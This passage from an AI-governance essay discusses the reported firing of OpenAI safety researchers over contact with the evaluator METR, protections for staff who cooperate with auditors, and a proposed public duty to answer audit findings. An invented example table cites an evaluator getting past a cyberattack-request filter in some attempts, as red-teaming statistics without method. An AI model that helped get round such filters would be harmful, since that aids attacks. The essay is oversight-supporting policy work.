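Evaluators learn a lot from staff. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them nothing, and that auditors primarily need access to people. An employee who knows which safeguard keeps failing can save evaluators weeks of searching, but only if the employee feels free to say so.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't give details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

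The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in a letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

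The public accounts are not enough to tell who is right. A company can legitimately forbid staff to share certain secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. It is also possible that the researchers gave METR information it needed and OpenAI found inconvenient. In its public statement, OpenAI did not say what information was involved or which rule the researchers had broken.

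The dismissals could affect later evaluations whichever account is correct. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who reads that a colleague lost his job after contact with an evaluator may answer only the exact question asked. The evaluator would then have the same badge and documents but would learn less, and might not realise it.

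Clear rules agreed in advance would protect both sides. A contract could list the few kinds of information staff must not share, name someone who can decide doubtful cases within a day, and protect employees who follow the procedure. It could also let the evaluator report publicly if the company punished someone for cooperating. The federal draft bill puts whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as independent verification, which makes sense because verification depends on staff being protected when they cooperate.

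### A duty to answer findings publicly

In Mascellino's account of the accord, auditors report to a board committee that has to make sure the company fixes problems, but the public isn't promised a reply. Outsiders would therefore be in the same position as the Belfer researchers, who found no qualifying response to 86% of significant-risk findings and couldn't tell how many of those problems the companies had fixed without saying so.

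A duty to respond would require a developer to answer each serious finding by a deadline, either by describing a change or by explaining why it had made none. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule for large platforms. For a frontier model, an entry in the public record might look like this invented example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Evaluator got past the filter on cyberattack requests in 6% of attempts |
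| Company's reply, day 30 | Accepts the finding |
| Change | New filter, in use from day 41 |
| Evaluator repeats the test, day 60 | Succeeds in 1% of attempts |
| Still open | Company will not remove the remaining 1%, because a stricter filter blocks too many legitimate requests |

This covers the steps that most assurance work leaves out, from accepting a finding to checking that the fix works. It would also give public credit to companies that already make repairs. Customers would learn something useful from the last row even though the company refused to go further.

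The work would be modest. The Belfer researchers found 179 significant-risk findings in 42 months, or about four a month across the whole industry. Compulsory audits will increase that number, but companies that already write a long system card for every model could probably add a few paragraphs. To prevent trivial complaints, the duty could apply only to findings that count as serious under the developer's own safety framework, as in the Belfer count. That would give developers a reason to weaken their frameworks, so a regulator would eventually have to set the threshold.

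The need for secrecy is a better objection, since details of a flaw or its repair can help attackers. Computer-security researchers deal with this by telling the maker first and publishing after an agreed period, often 90 days. A developer could likewise send a full reply to its evaluator and regulator at once and publish a short version after the repair. For a few findings, such as a method for producing a weapon, the public version might never contain more than the date, the type of risk and whether a retest succeeded.

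The duty could also discourage companies from finding problems. If only published findings required an answer, a developer would have a new reason to insist on confidentiality or hire an evaluator that finds little. The rule would therefore have to cover confidential findings too, and at least their number and status would have to be public. It would work better alongside assigned evaluators or pooled fees, which would stop developers from choosing evaluators that find little.

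Developers might also fill the record with phrases such as "we take this seriously and are reviewing it". Requiring them to accept or reject each finding would prevent the vaguest replies, and a retest by the original evaluator would show whether a repair worked. But a developer could still comply by rejecting every finding with a polite explanation. The duty to reply would have most effect where a customer, insurer or regulator had decided beforehand what to do about repeated rejections.

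Nobody has tested such a rule on frontier developers, so its effect on their models is a matter of judgement. A voluntary trial would be easy to start because the six signatories are about to sign contracts with auditors. Each contract could allow the auditor to publish a list of its serious findings, the company's replies and the retest results.
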